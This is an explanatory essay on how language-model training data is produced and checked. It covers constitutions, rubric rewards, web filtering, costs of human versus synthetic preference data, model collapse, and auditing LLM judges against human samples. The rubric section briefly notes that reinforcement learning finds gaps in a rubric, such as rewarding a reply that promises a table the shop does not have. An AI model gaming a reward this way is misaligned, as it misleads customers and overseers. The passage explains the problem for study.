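Anthropic published a list of principles for its Claude models in May 2023 and replaced it with an 84-page document in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one reason was that Claude had trouble applying the old guidelines to situations they didn't mention. The new document states what Anthropic wants and why, and Anthropic argues in *Claude’s new constitution* that including the reasons makes good values more likely to develop in training. The document also keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons.

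The constitution's role in training has also grown. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses it to rank responses and produce synthetic data. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* adds that Claude generates many kinds of this data, including data meant to help it learn and understand the constitution. In the original method, the training examples did not include the principles.

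A longer text can settle more cases and explain what to do in others, which should reduce the ambiguity of a rule like "choose the less harmful answer". But it also makes errors harder to trace. When a label comes from one sentence and one pair of answers, a researcher can change the sentence and see whether the label changes. With the 84 pages of connected reasoning in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it's much harder to tell which passage was responsible. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the document, which applies only to the company's general-access models. Some specialised models don't fully fit it.

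OpenAI trains its reasoning models on written rules through a method called deliberative alignment, which it described in December 2024. A model receives a prompt with the relevant safety rules and writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge model, which also has the rules, discards poor examples. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and use the remaining examples for SFT, so that the model learns to recall the rules and reason about them when they aren't in the prompt. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules scores new answers. People write the rules but none of the example answers.

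### Rubrics as rewards

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt or one type of task, and an LLM judge can use it to assign a reward. Lambert describes rubric-based rewards as a way to extend reinforcement learning to questions whose answers a program can't simply check.

The furniture shop could write this rubric for the customer whose table hasn't arrived:

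| Criterion | Points | Long apology | Two-line reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges that the table is missing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Offers a replacement or refund | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gives a date for the next step | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reward (points divided by 10) | | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The rubric states exactly what earns a reward, so length and politeness can't raise the score unless they influence the judge. If the model behaves badly, the shop can see which criterion to change. But a reply that promises a new table tomorrow also scores 1.0, even if the shop has none in stock. Like a labelling function, a rubric misses whatever its author didn't think of, and reinforcement learning tends to find these gaps because exploiting them increases the reward.

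Rubrics also bring back some of the human labour that principles removed, because a good rubric has to fit its prompt. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and 262 doctors helped to create them. A developer can have a model write the rubrics instead, but a person then has to check that they reward the right things.

### A prompt that selects web pages

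An LLM's judgement can also determine which text a language model is trained on before it is trained to follow instructions. In 2024, the AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. The researchers wrote a short prompt describing a scale from 0 to 5, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters used it to score about 460,000 pages. They then trained a small classifier to predict these scores and used it to rate all of FineWeb, a collection of about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept only the pages that scored at least 3, which contained 1.3 trillion tokens.

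In Hugging Face's tests, training on the selected pages instead of the full collection raised a small model's accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and from 46% to 57% on ARC (school science questions). People contributed to the selection mainly by wording the scale in a single prompt and choosing the cutoff. They also chose to aim at school-level material, because the LLM otherwise favoured highly technical pages.

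However, the tests resemble the prompt, so a filter that selects school-level teaching should help a model with school science questions. That improvement doesn't show that the selection suits everything people want from a model. A forum thread about fixing a leaking tap may score low on educational value and still be what a user needs. Since the filter removes more than 90% of the text, a model trained only on the rest would learn from few such pages. Nemotron-CC, a later collection from NVIDIA, combines several quality classifiers, so it keeps more of the good text that any single one would discard.

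## What a fixed budget buys: human against synthetic data

Lee and colleagues gave people and a language model the same pairs to label, but $400 buys different numbers of human and machine labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) therefore compared datasets of equal cost in *Human or Synthetic?*. They trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) on either human or synthetic preference pairs. The two tasks were giving helpful replies and summarising Reddit posts.

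An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 generated the synthetic data. For the helpfulness task, the researchers gave it a description of an imaginary user and had it generate both sides of a short conversation, ending with two alternative replies. For summarisation, it generated a post and two summaries. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, then compared each pair 32 times, and its majority choice became the label.

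| | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a human pair | $1.30 | $1.30 |
| Price of a synthetic pair | $0.0102 | $0.0194 |
| Human pairs for $400 | 307 | 307 |
| Synthetic pairs for $400 | About 39,000 | About 21,000 |

Judging accounts for almost all of the price of the synthetic data. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost about $16, and comparing them cost $1,053. On average, a single vote matched the final label 92% of the time, so using one vote per pair would have changed roughly 8% of the labels and lowered the price to about a twentieth of a cent per pair.

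### Quick gains, then a plateau

Each model first trained on the preferred responses with SFT, then on the pairs with DPO. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the model's responses to 2,048 test prompts with the preferred responses in the test sets of Anthropic's helpfulness data and TL;DR. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

The synthetic data brought most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars. The win rate then levelled off for Llama and Qwen. Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, while the share of its replies that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues think more examples from one small generator add less and less that is new, and that training on them can eventually do harm.

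The best human data for this task came from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines. Budgets of $100 to $1,000 bought only 76 to 769 pairs, which barely changed the models' performance. With 10,000 pairs, which cost $13,000, Llama and Qwen did better than they had with any amount of synthetic data, but Olmo still did worse.

The researchers spent no more than $1,000 on synthetic data alone, so they were comparing the $13,000 human datasets with much cheaper synthetic ones. More pairs from the same generator probably wouldn't have helped, given the plateau. But a developer with $13,000 could also pay for a stronger generator, which might reach a higher plateau, and the study didn't test that.

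On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama's win rate reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and small amounts of human data made it worse:

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

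Getting Qwen back to its original level took about $7,800 of human data. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset was enough to disturb a skill the model already had but not enough to improve it. Olmo and Llama started with win rates near zero, so their win rates could hardly fall.

The order of training may also have put the small human datasets at a disadvantage. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) divided fixed budgets between SFT examples and preference pairs. With fewer than 1,000 examples, using the whole budget for SFT worked best. With larger budgets, the best share for preference pairs grew, often to about three quarters, but removing SFT hurt performance, especially in mathematics. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. Banerjee and colleagues used both stages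 at every budget, including those that bought only a few hundred human pairs.

### Mixtures and Reddit votes

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a mixture could combine the quick gains from synthetic data with the higher ceiling of human data. They spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on synthetic data. In nearly every case, the mixture did worse than the better source alone, and sometimes it did worse than both. For Llama's summaries, every mixture had a win rate between 52% and 56%.

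These mixtures contained far more synthetic data than their budgets suggest. Spending 5% of $13,000 on synthetic helpfulness data buys about 64,000 pairs, while the other 95% buys 9,500 human ones. Even a 1% share buys about 13,000 synthetic pairs, which still outnumber the 9,900 human pairs. The formula for the ratio is:

human pairs / synthetic pairs = (human share of budget / synthetic share of budget) × (synthetic price / human price)

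Because a human example costs roughly 130 times as much as a synthetic one, a developer who wants equal numbers of each has to spend more than 99% of the budget on people.

Models trained on HelpSteer3 also wrote longer replies to helpfulness prompts, averaging 288 tokens compared with 82 for models trained on synthetic data. A model trained on both gets conflicting examples of reply length. This may be one reason the mixtures failed, though the researchers suggest only that mixing diluted the better source.

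Human sources also differed widely. In the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), preferences are inferred from Reddit votes. A comment counts as better than another if it was posted later but still received a higher score. Models trained on SHP scored below the untrained baseline in all three families. The problem persisted when the data was restricted to four question-and-answer forums, with only one pair per post and only pairs with a large difference in score.

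SHP is a good counterexample to the idea that human data must be closer to human intent than synthetic data. People cast the votes in SHP, but they may have been rewarding a joke, or a comment that many readers happened to see. Nobody had asked them which comment would be the most helpful reply from an assistant. The comments also weren't written in an assistant's style, so SFT taught the models to sound like forum users.

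### What the win rate leaves open

The cost curves are based on gpt-oss-20b's judgments of which dataset produces better responses. To check whether people would agree, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task, using the same instructions as the model.

| Who is compared | Helpfulness: agreement (kappa) | Summarisation: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
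| First researcher and the judge | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second researcher and the judge | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |

The judge agreed with each researcher about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. But with only 50 comparisons, each percentage has a margin of error of 11 to 14 points. On summaries, the researchers agreed so little that matching their rate of agreement is a low standard. A small human sample can also statistically correct a judge's scores, but the researchers used theirs only to measure agreement.

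This check could not reveal a fault in the instructions either, because the judge and the researchers followed the same ones. For summaries, the judge was to consider accuracy and coverage only if both summaries were acceptable in format and conciseness. Models trained on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, while those trained on TL;DR averaged 213. For readers who care more about missing details than brevity, the win rate may overstate the advantage of synthetic data.

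In the summarisation test, the references were preferred summaries from TL;DR, the same collection that supplied the human training data. A model that imitated those summaries perfectly would win only about half the time. DPO can take a model further, but win rates of 53% and 59% are roughly what one would expect from successful imitation. The synthetic summaries came from a newer model, which may have written better ones, so some of the gap could come from who wrote the summaries rather than who chose between them.

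The human price is also uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues took it from a 2022 project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 conversations, or $1.30 to $1.55 each. Those workers were trying to provoke harmful responses from a model, which is a different task from comparing replies. Varying the price from $1.00 to $1.60 didn't change the conclusions, but SHP's creators paid for no annotation, and HelpSteer3's three to five annotators per pair probably cost more than $1.60.

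The synthetic price covers only the cost of running the two models. Tülu 3 had already learned from example responses, and Qwen-3-32B had its own training, so people's earlier work contributed to every synthetic pair. A developer can reasonably ignore the cost of that work because both models are free to download, but it matters when judging whether machines can replace human participation. The study shows that a developer can reuse other people's work very cheaply, but it doesn't show that a developer can do without that work.

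### When 125 human examples help

The failed mixtures seem to contradict an earlier finding, from *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2025), that a few human examples can noticeably improve a mostly synthetic dataset. Ashok and May studied two tasks, deciding whether a supplied text supports a claim and answering questions about a supplied text. They had GPT-3.5 read texts from eight existing datasets and write new claims or questions with their answers. They then replaced human examples with synthetic ones while keeping the training set the same size.

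On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones did little damage, but replacing the last 10% did much more. In a closer test with 5,000 training examples, models trained on 125 human and 4,875 synthetic examples reliably did better than models trained on synthetic examples alone. The pattern also held when other models generated the synthetic data and in three other languages.

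The synthetic questions and answers were longer than the human ones and copied more of the source text. People mostly asked about the beginning of a text, while GPT-3.5 drew on more of it. Since the tests were also human-written, a few human examples might have helped only by teaching the models how the annotators wrote. To check this, Ashok and May trained claim-checking models on some datasets and tested them on another. More synthetic data still lowered accuracy, so familiarity with one group's habits can't explain the whole effect.

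They also estimated how many more synthetic examples would bring the same improvement as 200 human ones. Dividing that number by 200 gives the price ratio at which the two cost the same:

| Dataset | Synthetic examples equal to 200 human ones (median estimate) | Human data is cheaper if one example costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 237 | 1.2 synthetic examples |
| ROPES | 6,006 | 30 synthetic examples |
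| WANLI | 16,905 | 85 synthetic examples |
| FairyTaleQA | 36,901 | 185 synthetic examples |

In Banerjee and colleagues' study, a human pair cost the same as 127 synthetic pairs for helpfulness and 67 for summarisation. Human data would be the better purchase only for FairyTaleQA at a ratio of 127, and for WANLI as well at 67. The prices come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it makes the two papers look much less contradictory, because a human example can be worth dozens of synthetic ones and still cost more than they do. The larger estimates also extrapolate a fitted curve a long way, and Ashok and May advise against taking them literally. They suspect that in some cases no amount of synthetic data would reach the same performance.

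The tasks and tests probably explain more of the difference. Ashok and May's tasks mostly have right answers, and they scored models against human-written answers, which gives human examples an advantage. Banerjee and colleagues' tasks are open-ended, so a model could do well by writing in a way that people never demonstrated, if the judge liked it.

The makeup of the mixtures also matters. In Ashok and May's study, the human and synthetic examples used the same collection of texts, and the prompts for GPT-3.5 included human examples, so even the "purely synthetic" data had some human guidance. The human examples that replaced a few synthetic ones resembled the rest. In the helpfulness mixtures, by contrast, HelpSteer3 and the synthetic conversations differed in source, prompts and length.

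Nobody has yet combined the two designs by adding 125 well-matched human pairs to Banerjee and colleagues' 39,000 synthetic ones. At their price, the human pairs would cost $162.50. Banerjee and colleagues recommend testing whether small amounts of targeted human data can raise the plateau reached with synthetic data.

### Model collapse

Olmo's decline at $1,000 differs from model collapse, which develops over several generations as each model learns from the output of earlier ones. The researchers trained each model on synthetic data only once. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages of collapse. Models first lose rare kinds of text, and later their output becomes narrow and barely resembles the original data.

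Rare cases can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one in 1,000 messages to the furniture shop concerns a dangerous fault. A perfect copy of the message distribution that generates 1,000 new messages will produce none about such a fault with probability

(1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the next model learns only from those messages, it cannot recover the missing case. Real models also make errors when learning the distribution, which can make this loss of information worse.

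Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect by fine-tuning a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then fine-tuning each later generation on text produced by the one before. Performance fell over the generations when they used none of the original text after the first, but fell only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it in each generation.

Language models do much better when synthetic data is added to the original data than when it replaces it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small language models on children's stories. Test error rose when each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed the same or fell when the output was added to all the earlier data, including the original stories. Error also rose, though more slowly, when they used an equally large dataset that was entirely synthetic,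 so a larger dataset alone did not prevent the problem.

They explain this with a simple linear model. Let the error after the first round be one unit. If the data are replaced each round with a new set of the same size, every round adds another full unit. If the data accumulate, the new examples in round i are only 1/i of the total. They shift the model by about that fraction, so they add about 1/i² to the squared error.

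| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace it with ever larger synthetic sets | Add to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | At most 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | At most 1.6 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | At most 1.64 |

This result concerns whether errors keep growing, not whether synthetic data is as good as human data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still end up worse than one trained only on real data. The "original" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a fixed source of data, not human authorship, prevented collapse there.

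Researchers disagree about how serious the risk is in practice. According to a survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), one theoretical result implies that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, but other researchers argue that many of the catastrophic cases depend on unrealistic training. The risk also depends on the kind of synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found no sign of collapse after one round of training on model-rephrased web text, but it did find some signs with model-written textbook-style data.

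When synthetic data is used to teach a model to follow instructions, the main danger may be the loss of uncommon skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) studies models that generate their own instructions for the next round and warns that their coverage of such skills can shrink. The average win rate may hardly change when this happens, since faults that appear in one message in 1,000 will show up only about twice in a test with 2,048 prompts. Keeping the original human data is a cheap way to protect against this loss, since the developer has already paid for it.

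### Experts, rubrics and task environments

Demand for human data has grown even as synthetic data has become cheaper, but developers increasingly want it from people with professional knowledge. By November 2025, Axios had reported in *New gig alert* (2025) that Mercor, a San Francisco company, paid doctors and lawyers to train AI, and that OpenAI was reportedly working with former investment bankers.

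Pay for AI trainers varies widely. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the average at $31 an hour in early 2026, with a range from $12 to more than $200. Mercor recruits these workers, so it has an interest in making the work sound attractive. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Mercor's own average is $111, and its advertisements offer doctors $110 to $250 and lawyers $60 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found a rate of $400 for attorneys in October. These are mostly advertised rates, and they don't guarantee steady work. Dagens PS also cites a Finnish report on Swedish-language data labelling, in which a company promised €26 an hour but workers described earning as little as €3.

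At such wages, $1.30 per pair looks very low. If three specialists each spend five minutes on a pair at $111 an hour, their pay alone comes to about $28. At that price, $13,000 buys roughly 470 pairs. Training on so few pairs would not have moved the HelpSteer3-trained models far from their baseline, unless expert labels are much more useful per pair. Human data overtook synthetic data at 10,000 pairs, which would cost about $280,000.

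Developers have responded partly by giving experts different work. Josh Dzieza described this work in a March 2026 feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, which 科技迷M (2026) translated into Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*. One worker, Katya, joined several hundred people who wrote questions for a chatbot, each with an ideal answer and a detailed rubric. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. According to the feature, the work changed because ratings had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were often unreliable. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write the criteria for work that a program can't check, such as a financial analysis.

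Experts may also help build a task environment, a simulated workplace in which a model practises. For example, the model might have to make a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program. A grader, either a program or an LLM with a rubric, scores each attempt. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. The environment costs extra. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, according to SemiAnalysis, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost as much as $300,000.

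A single task can therefore cost as much as hundreds of preference pairs, but a model can attempt it many times. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example with 64 attempts per training run and five runs. A $1,000 task would then cost about $3 per scored attempt, and further attempts would require no more human labour. The same example puts the computing cost at $2,400 per task:

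64 attempts × 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 5 runs = $2,400

Mechanize sells such tasks and uses this calculation to argue that developers should buy expensive ones. Despite this interest, the argument is reasonable, because a bad task wastes computing as well as the money paid for it. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered it most important that a model couldn't earn a high score without completing the task. They also said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, which includes making sure they don't just use a language model.

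Working conditions can undermine the expertise developers pay for. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications specialist describes a client that sharply reduced the time allowed per task and withheld pay for work that took longer. Wilkins's *Short Changed* reports that companies including Mercor ended thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower rates. In the Skywork experiments, the largest improvement came from a protocol that required annotators to look things up. An annotator who loses an hour's pay for exceeding the time limit has a strong reason to skip that step, however well qualified they are.

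### The cost of data and the cost of computing

How large developers' spending on human data appears depends heavily on what it is compared with. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimate that the main data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was about 3.1 times the cost of computing for that year's leading models. Their computing figure covers only the final training runs of six models, leaving out experiments, failed runs and data-centre construction. Their data figure is the companies' total revenue, which may include work for other customers and other models.

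Some of their examples also rest on an assumed price. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they compare $360 of computing with $60,000 for 600 training examples, assuming $100 per example. Even at $10 each, the data would cost about 17 times as much as the computing, but this project was small and started from an existing model.

Human data looks much cheaper when compared with a developer's total computing budget. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on task environments over a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If Anthropic spent $1 billion on environments, that would be about 2.5% of its annual computing cost at the later rate. The two figures cover different periods, and the $1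 billion excludes other kinds of human data, so the real share could be considerably higher.

Neither comparison includes most of the human writing that language models learn from, because developers seldom pay for it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training sets of 64 language models from scratch. Even assuming low wages, it would be 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. No developer has paid that much, and the one-cent price of a synthetic pair doesn't include this cost either.

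## Checking machine labels against a small human sample

Banerjee and colleagues judged 50 comparisons per task themselves, enough to estimate roughly how often they agreed with their LLM judge. After a machine labels every item, people can also relabel a larger random sample and use it to correct the machine's overall result. Such an audit estimates how good the labels are as a whole, whereas RLTHF sent people the labels most likely to be wrong.

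### Correcting an average

The usual way to combine the two sets of labels is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It estimates the average human label like this:

estimate = average machine label on all N items + average of (human label − machine label) on the n audited items

Suppose an LLM judge marks 100,000 of the furniture shop's draft replies as acceptable or not, and it accepts 80%. Customers then check 500 randomly chosen replies:

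| | Customer accepts | Customer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 350 | 50 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 90 |

The judge was too generous on 10% of the replies and too harsh on 2%. The correction is therefore −8 points, and the corrected figure is 72%. Its uncertainty comes from both sets of labels:

variance ≈ var(machine) / N + var(human − machine) / n = 0.16 / 100,000 + 0.1136 / 500 ≈ 0.00023

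The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this, or 3.0 points. The 500 customer labels alone would also give 72%, but with a margin of 3.9 points. The shop would need about 880 customer labels to get a 3.0-point margin without the judge.

The judge's labels help because a random sample can contain too many good replies by chance. If the judge accepts 84% of the sample but only 80% of all replies, the sample is probably a little too favourable, and the formula adjusts for that. Without an audit, the judge's own 80% has a margin of error of only a quarter of a point but is about 8 points too high. Labelling another 100,000 replies by machine would narrow that margin without correcting the error.

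Angelopoulos and colleagues' intervals are valid however inaccurate the machine's labels are, but inaccurate labels make them wider. If the judge labeled each reply by tossing a coin, the margin would be 5.9 points, and the shop would do better to ignore the judge's labels. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore multiplies the machine's labels by a weight, which can be zero. For the shop, the best weight is about 0.78, which lowers the margin slightly, to 2.9 points.

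A weight of zero is fairly common in practice. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, compared an LLM's predictions with people's survey answers. The best weight was zero for 26 of 68 questions in a survey on economic behaviour and for 40 of 133 in an election survey. The LLM agreed with people fairly often in the first survey. But a judge that accepts every reply can also agree with most customers, and its labels don't show which replies customers will reject.

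Keeping the machine's probabilities instead of rounding them to a yes or no also helps. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three LLMs label news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, then estimated how the labels varied between groups of texts, such as comments from different websites. After correction with human labels, probabilities gave errors 3% to 21% smaller than rounded labels did in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Without correction, probabilities gave smaller errors in only five.

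Correction can make an estimate worse when the machine's labels have little bias. On the hate-speech comments, the rounded labels from one model, Qwen3-32B, had a typical error of 3.3 points without correction and 6.3 points after a direct correction with human labels for 300 comments. The human labels alone gave an error of 5.2 points. Wang and Li could compare these errors only because they had human labels for the whole collection, and a developer with just 300 labels would have had no good way to tell that the uncorrected estimate was better.

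### The individual labels stay wrong

If the shop's audit is representative, about 12,000 of the judge's 100,000 labels are wrong. The audit identified 60 of them. The shop now knows that customers would accept about 72% of the replies, but it doesn't know which other labels to change, so a model trained on the labels will still learn from nearly 12,000 mistakes.

Writing the correction separately for each item makes this easier to see. In the form that Wang and Li use, an item that nobody audits keeps its machine label, and an audited item gets:

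corrected label = machine label + (human label − machine label) / probability of an audit

Each reply had a 1 in 200 chance of being audited. If the judge accepted an audited reply (1) but the customer rejected it (0), its corrected label is 1 − 200 = −199. The corrected labels average exactly 0.72 across all 100,000 replies, but −199 makes no sense as a training label for a single reply.

The audit is still useful for decisions about training data that depend on averages. The shop could audit the output of two labelling prompts and keep the better one, or find that the judge is too generous mainly on refund requests and rewrite that part of the guideline. It could also decide that the labels aren't good enough to train on.

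### How to spend the money

When both kinds of label cost money, the variance formula also gives the best division of a budget between them:

human labels / machine labels = √( var(human − machine) × machine price / ( var(machine) × human price ) )

Suppose a human label costs 8 cents and a machine label a tenth of a cent, roughly the prices in the TikTok study. With the shop's error rates, the best ratio is about one human label for every 11 machine labels. A budget of $100 buys about 11,700 machine labels for $12 and 1,100 human labels for $88, which gives a margin of 2.1 points. Spending the whole budget on human labels would buy 1,250 of them and give a margin of 2.5 points. So most of the budget should go to human labels, even when machine labels are 80 times cheaper.

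This calculation is for someone who wants only the average. A developer who needs training data has to machine-label every item anyway, and so only has to choose how many to audit. In the shop's first audit, the machine labels contributed less than 1% of the variance, so halving the margin of error would take about four times as many customer labels.

An audit often has to cover several questions, such as whether replies are polite and whether they solve the customer's problem. Ye and Yoganarasimhan derive a rule for dividing human answers among them:

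answers for a question ∝ √( importance × remaining variance / price per answer )

The remaining variance is what is left after making the best use of the machine's labels. If it is 0.04 for politeness and 0.16 for solving the problem, the question about solving the problem should get twice as many human answers. If checking a solution also costs four times as much as checking politeness, both questions should get the same number.

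Nobody knows the remaining variance before asking people, so Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a model to predict it from the wording of questions in earlier surveys. Mistakes in these predictions waste some answers but don't bias the final estimates. Compared with giving every question the same number of people and using no LLM, the full method lowered the squared error by 11.4% in the first survey and 10.5% in the election survey, equivalent to saving about one human answer in ten. Correcting the LLM's answers while keeping the same number of people on every question lowered the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%, so most of the benefit came from assigning more people to the harder questions.

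### Choosing audits along the way

Human labels collected so far can also guide which items to audit next. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) make an item's chance of being audited proportional to the standard deviation of human labels on similar items, which they estimate from earlier audits. If 95% of people accept one type of reply and 50% accept another, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.50, so replies of the second type are about 2.3 times as likely to be audited.

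Every item has some chance of being checked by a person, and each human label is weighted by the inverse of that chance. The label for an item with a 2% chance counts 50 times, and the label for an item with a 20% chance counts 5 times. This weighting removes the bias from checking difficult items more often. Because every item can be selected, people also see some of the mistakes the machine made with high confidence.

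Checking results repeatedly also makes ordinary confidence intervals less reliable. A single 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time, but a team that checks the interval at ten equally spaced points during data collection has about a 19% chance that at least one misses it. If the team stops as soon as the result looks good enough, it is too likely to stop when random error has made the result look better than it is. Gao and colleagues calculate wider intervals that have a fixed chance of all containing the true value, however often the team checks, so it can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough.

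In their test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, this method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. But being able to stop at any time requires more labels. A simple random sample with a size fixed in advance needs at most about 385 labels for an ordinary 95% interval of the same width. The method is therefore most attractive when labels keep arriving and someone will check the results along the way regardless.

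*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well an LLM judge's scores track people's. The program draws 20 random sets of items, measures how well the judge agrees with several other LLMs on each, and sends people the set in which this agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. This method gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate, but across 15 datasets it lowered the average error by 18.7% compared with labeling a random set, which is equivalent to needing 32.5% fewer human labels. In one medical case, it saved $1,041.67 of experts' time.

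This works if a set of items typical of how LLMs agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. If the judge and the other LLMs make the same mistakes, comparing their labels won't reveal them, and the chosen set may contain too few or too many of the items they get wrong.

### Why more judges add little

A developer might hope to avoid audits by averaging the answers of many LLMs. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested this on three tasks with 32 models from ten companies. In two tasks, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. Each task had 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, so the researchers could compare the models' votes with the full distribution of human labels.

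They calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would come as close to that spread as the 32 judges did. Suppose people's answers to an item split 60%, 30% and 10%, while the judges' split 90%, 10% and 0%. The judges' squared error is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. One random person's answer has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and the average of m people's answers has 0.54 / m. This equals the judges' error when m = 0.54 / 0.14, so the judges are about as accurate as 3.9 people.

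| Task | Human labels that 32 judges are worth | Estimate for unlimited similar judges |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Choosing an explanation | 3.4 | 3.7 |

On a fourth task, recognising toxic comments, a different panel of 32 models was worth only 1.5 human labels.

The reason is that the judges tend to err together. If judges' errors have the same variance and any two have a correlation of c, then k judges reduce the variance of the average as much as this number of independent ones:

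effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

With a correlation of 0.4 between judges' errors, 32 judges are equivalent to 2.4 independent judges, and adding more can never raise this above 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. Averaging reduces the errors that judges make independently, but if most of them label a sarcastic complaint as praise, the average will be wrong too. Reordering the answer options for the same judges changed some labels, but the new errors were still strongly correlated with those of the other judges.

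Choosing judges carefully helped more than enlarging the panel. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two with models whose errors were less similar. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet they made the panel's majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and lowered its squared distance from human opinion by 10% to 25%. The researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

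Panels can still be a reasonable purchase despite these results, because at a tenth of a cent per label, 32 judges cost about 3 cents, less than one crowd worker's label in the TikTok study. The tasks also required one short answer and no written reasoning, and the results may differ for preference pairs. But a few hundred human labels can reveal an error that all the judges share, which a panel can't do.

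### Error and disagreement

The shop's audit treats each customer's label as correct. When two customers label the same reply differently, one of them may have misread it, or they may want different things. Asking both again a week later would help distinguish these cases. If one changes her answer, at least one of her labels was probably a mistake. If both repeat their answers, more labels won't resolve the disagreement.

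Older statistical methods assume that each item has one true label and estimate each annotator's error rate from disagreements among annotators, much as Snorkel's label model does for rules. This is sensible when the question is whether a reply gives the right delivery date, but if the question is whether a reply is too blunt, the same method will treat a customer with minority tastes as an unreliable annotator.

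The audit's design determines which average it estimates. Suppose each of the shop's replies is acceptable to 60% of its customers. If one random customer checks each audited reply, the estimate will be about 60%. If a large group checks each reply and the shop keeps only the majority's answer, the estimate will be 100%. Both figures are correct, but the second doesn't show that 40% of customers find each reply unacceptable.

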